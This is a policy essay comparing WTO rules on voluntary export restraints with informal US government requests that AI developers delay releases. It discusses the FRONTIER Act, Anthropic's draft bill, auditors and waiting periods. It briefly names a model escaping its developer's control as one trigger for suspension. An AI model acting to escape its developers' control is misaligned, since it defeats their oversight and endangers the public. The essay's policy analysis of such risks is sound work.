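Article XIX of the GATT already let a government impose a "safeguard", an emergency restriction on imports, if a surge of imports was seriously injuring a domestic industry. But the government had to show that the surge resulted from unforeseen developments, restrict imports from every country that supplied the product, and either compensate those countries or accept retaliation.

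Tancredi's *Still Going “Grey” After All These Years?* explains that a VER avoided these costs. The importing government could single out one country without proving injury, and could bypass parliament and the courts. The exporting country went along partly because its companies kept the scarcity rent. According to *Safeguards*, a guide from METI, MITI's successor, importing governments found the formal conditions hard to meet and would "request or force" exporters to limit their exports. The American car case fits this account, since officials turned to a VER after the industry's formal petitions failed.

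GATT members used the formal safeguard procedure only about 150 times in nearly fifty years. Twenty-four formal safeguards were in force in early 1991, compared with almost 300 informal restraint agreements, not counting secret agreements or any in the textile trade.

### The WTO ban

VERs conflicted with the GATT's rules against quantity limits and discrimination, and with its requirement that governments publish their trade rules. They also tended to spread. When one country limited its exports, a second could fill the gap, so the importer would ask that country for a limit too. Meanwhile the first country sent its surplus elsewhere, and other importers asked for limits of their own. METI adds that VERs risked making the formal safeguard procedure meaningless.

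The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards*, which took effect in 1995, combined a ban on VERs with a revised legal procedure. Under Article 11, a government may not "seek, take or maintain" a VER or any similar measure, so even asking for one breaks the rule. Governments also may not encourage private companies to adopt an equivalent restraint. Other articles set conditions for a legal safeguard:

- The government must hold a public investigation, hear the companies affected and publish its reasons. It can keep confidential information secret.
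- The restriction must apply to the product whatever country it comes from.
- It can last four years, or eight with an extension. If it is to last more than three years, the government must review it by the halfway point.
- In an emergency, the government can act on a preliminary finding for up to 200 days. It should do so by raising tariffs, and it must refund the money if the full investigation finds no injury.

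In return, importing countries could use safeguards for up to three years without facing retaliation, provided imports had risen in absolute terms. If both sides agree, the exporting country can administer a safeguard quota itself, as Japan did with cars. The agreement does not allow a restraint without a public case or an end date, and the thirteen-year car restraint would have failed both requirements.

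The ban doesn't cover the request to OpenAI, because the US government was dealing with an American company and wasn't protecting an industry from imports. The ban's conditions are still a useful model for AI.

### Informal restraints after the ban

By January 2000 governments had ended all the VERs they had reported to the WTO. The last was a European limit on Japanese cars. But new restraints had already appeared. In 1997 Norway agreed to limit its salmon exports to the European Community for five years, and legal scholars saw a softwood lumber agreement between the United States and Canada as another revival of VERs.

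A restraint can return quickly after it ends, as happened with textiles. The old quotas on Chinese textiles ended in January 2005, and in June China and the European Union agreed new limits on ten categories. By August imports of some products had reached the limits, and Chinese clothes piled up in European ports until the two sides made another deal in September. The United States signed its own agreement with China in November. These limits were probably legal, because China had accepted special textile restrictions when it joined the WTO.

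Tancredi sees two main weaknesses in the ban. It doesn't cover restraints that companies arrange without government involvement, so it may encourage private deals. It is also hard to enforce, because only governments can bring a WTO case and the two that agreed to a restraint both benefit from it. The consumers who pay for the restraint can't bring one. When Tancredi wrote, no government had brought a WTO case against a VER. The legal procedure also remained unattractive, because WTO tribunals interpreted its conditions so strictly that governments using it usually lost.

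A ban on informal AI requests could fail for similar reasons. Officials would have little reason to obey it if the legal alternative were too slow, and a developer that wanted their goodwill might not object. Customers are better placed to challenge a restriction than they are at the WTO, at least when the government issues an order. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes a lawsuit by Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access to Anthropic's models in June. A customer would have much less to challenge if the developer had officially chosen the delay itself.

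### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The main AI safety bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 and that the House referred it to two committees the same day. It had gone no further by early September and was still before Congress in October.

Under the bill's text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Commerce Department would license independent evaluators, and the largest developers would have to hire one. Developers would not need a licence to release a model. The evaluator would report at least every six months, and its work would also cover the developer's internal use of its models, which a release delay does not affect.

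The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes a separate emergency power that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a full written finding and would expire after 90 days, unless the Secretary made a new one. Each order would have to state its grounds and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

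Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to go to court before suspending a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to show a federal court a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.

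Shakeel Hashim of Transformer objected that this would make a dangerous model much harder to block than under the FRONTIER Act. Both bills use harm thresholds of about $1 billion or 50 people, so the difference comes mainly from who decides first. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of its draft that overrides state laws, but it has not announced a change to the court requirement. It has an obvious interest in that requirement, since it lost two models because of a Commerce Department letter in June.

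Based on the public facts, the government would have struggled to justify the June directive under either bill. The FRONTIER Act covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help is not otherwise publicly available, and Anthropic had found that less capable models could identify the same software flaws. But the Act would still have let the Secretary take Fable 5 offline before arguing this point.

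Whether officials should act before a court rules depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Suppose, with invented figures, that blocking a model costs its developer and customers $20 million a day, and that leaving a dangerous model online would cause $200 million a day in damage. Acting before the ruling is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 20/200, or 10%. For a possible catastrophe, even a small chance could justify it. American judges can issue temporary orders within a day in urgent cases, so Anthropic's rule need not be slow. But officials who have just learned of a danger may not yet have the proof a judge would want.

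Under the FRONTIER Act's generous time limits, a provisional order followed by a final one could last 135 days, longer than the 90-day lead in the earlier example. At $10 million a day, the provisional order alone could cost the developer $450 million. The Secretary would have to lift an order once the developer met its conditions, so how long an order lasts may depend more on those conditions than on its expiry date.

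The bill also leaves a gap that trade negotiators closed. It would make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but the sponsors' summary does not mention requests. If a request doesn't count as a restriction, officials could keep asking developers to wait without meeting any of the bill's conditions.

### Auditors, temporary powers and self-regulation

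In a piece published by the Foundation for American Innovation in June, Dean Ball proposed that the government license private auditors. The auditors would first check whether developers follow their own safety plans, and could later help write common standards. Ball argued that private bodies could pay technical experts more than a government agency can and could win acceptance abroad more easily. Ball was about to join OpenAI and presented the plan as a personal proposal.

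Ball would regulate the company rather than each model, because developers release many models and may soon update them continuously, and because a capability that takes enormous computing power today will take much less within 18 months. The falling computing requirement is a problem for the FRONTIER Act, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Act lets officials raise that threshold, but Ball's argument implies that they may need to lower it.

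The weakest part of the plan is the reward for taking part. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed protecting certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. But Rogers found that makers of medical devices took more care after they lost a similar protection. Ball also suggests preferring certified companies for government contracts, which would reward them without the risk that they take less care.

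Evaluators may also be too lenient. Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. Licensing would help because a lenient evaluator could lose its licence. However, the FRONTIER Act would shield licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed.

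The Center for American Progress is more worried about the president's discretion. It accepts that the government may need a temporary power to restrict a model, and that another administration might have acted as this one did in June. It wants Congress to create the power by law, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule a decision.

Londono of the Cato Institute called the September accord "in many ways a positive step" but said it leaves questions unanswered. The accord is the closest thing so far to a published voluntary standard. The White House has published the companies' commitments and dates, as Stan reports, so outsiders can see whether each company hires an auditor on time, but they can't tell from the commitments how strict the audit must be. BBB National Programs argues in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*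 (2026) that a voluntary review becomes accountability only with standards, transparency and independent evaluation. The organisation runs self-regulation programmes for other industries, so it has a stake in this view. It also points out that courts and regulators often use voluntary standards to judge whether a company acted reasonably, so even companies that don't sign have a reason to follow them.

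### Licences and equal waiting periods

A licence would give the government the strongest control over releases, but it would be slow to set up. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, support requiring approval before release and think this would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. But they conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law and that ordinary agency procedure may be too slow for AI.

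The FRONTIER Act would license only evaluators, but its timetable suggests how long a licensing system could take to set up. If the Act became law on 1 January 2027, the Commerce Department would have until 30 June to write the rules. The largest developers would then have a year from the first evaluator's licence to hire an evaluator, so they might not need one until mid-2028. At the pace of Anthropic's last two Fable releases, a developer could release six more models in that time. The schedule also depends on an office that the Act does little to establish, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

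Even a well-run licensing agency would probably be slowest when a capability is new, as the FDA was with the first medical device of each kind. Frontier models often have new capabilities. Ball adds that developers learn which safeguards work partly by watching large numbers of people use a model. A licence that takes months would delay that learning as well as sales.

An equal waiting period is simpler and largely preserves each developer's lead over the others. The drawback is that safe models wait as long as dangerous ones. Suppose developers release ten covered models a year and two have a serious weakness:

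| Policy | Total days of delay | Dangerous models held back |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days for every model | 200 | 2 |
| 20 days for two models that officials choose correctly | 40 | 2 |
| 20 days for two models that officials choose wrongly | 40 | 0 |
| 5 days for every model, then 15 more for the two that fail a test | 80 | 2 |

A short test for every model, followed by a longer delay for those that fail, gets most of the benefit of equal treatment with less than half the total delay. This assumes five days is enough to find the weakness. If the test takes 15 days, the total rises to 160 days and the advantage is much smaller.

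Companies could also agree among themselves to an equal delay, but they would face the antitrust risk already described. An amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would require them to notify the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission in writing beforehand, stating the specific risk and the scope of the delay. A government request should also state these, among other things.

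### When an informal request is justified

The best argument for an informal request is that nobody can write a rule for a danger they haven't seen. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and the government didn't finish its framework until August. Until then, a request to wait was one of the few tools available. A request is also easy to adjust. OpenAI's preview ended after 13 days, when officials were satisfied, while an order under the FRONTIER Act could last for months. Ball, who strongly criticised the government's approach in June, conceded that any safety standard it wrote then might be irrelevant by September.

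Critics reply that officials with this much discretion can favour their friends. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and denying it to the Democrats, or holding back a company that competes with one the president's family has invested in. Chinese officials did favour well-connected companies when they handed out textile licences, and the damage was large. Nobody has shown that politics decided which organisations got GPT-5.6 early, but without published criteria it would be hard to find out.

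The need for speed is a much better reason for the first request about a new danger than for the fifth, because by then officials know what they are worried about and can write it down. The history of voluntary export restraints suggests that they won't do so unless forced to, since asking is easier than following a procedure. A request should therefore lapse after a few weeks, and officials who want to renew it should have to publish their reasons. If they are still making requests about the same danger six months later, they should replace them with a rule that applies to every developer.

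A right of appeal helps only if it is quick. A court date two months away does not help a developer facing a 13-day delay. In June, Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and HSF Kramer suggests that this may have been the faster way for the company to get its models back.

### What a request should state

| | What the request should state | What is public about the GPT-5.6 request |
|---|---|---|
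| Scope | The models it covers, who may use them in the meantime, and whether the developer's own staff may | Three models, with access for about 20 organisations |
| Length | How many days the tests need | OpenAI hoped for general release "in the coming weeks" |
| Grounds | The specific danger and the test result that would end the delay, with a public summary if the details are secret | An unnamed source cited the model's "Mythos-like" capability |
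| Equal treatment | Whether rivals with similar models face the same request, and how officials judge proposed preview customers | Nothing |
| Appeal | Who outside the requesting office can review the request, and within how many days | Nothing |
| Expiry | The date on which the request lapses unless officials renew it with new written reasons | Nothing |
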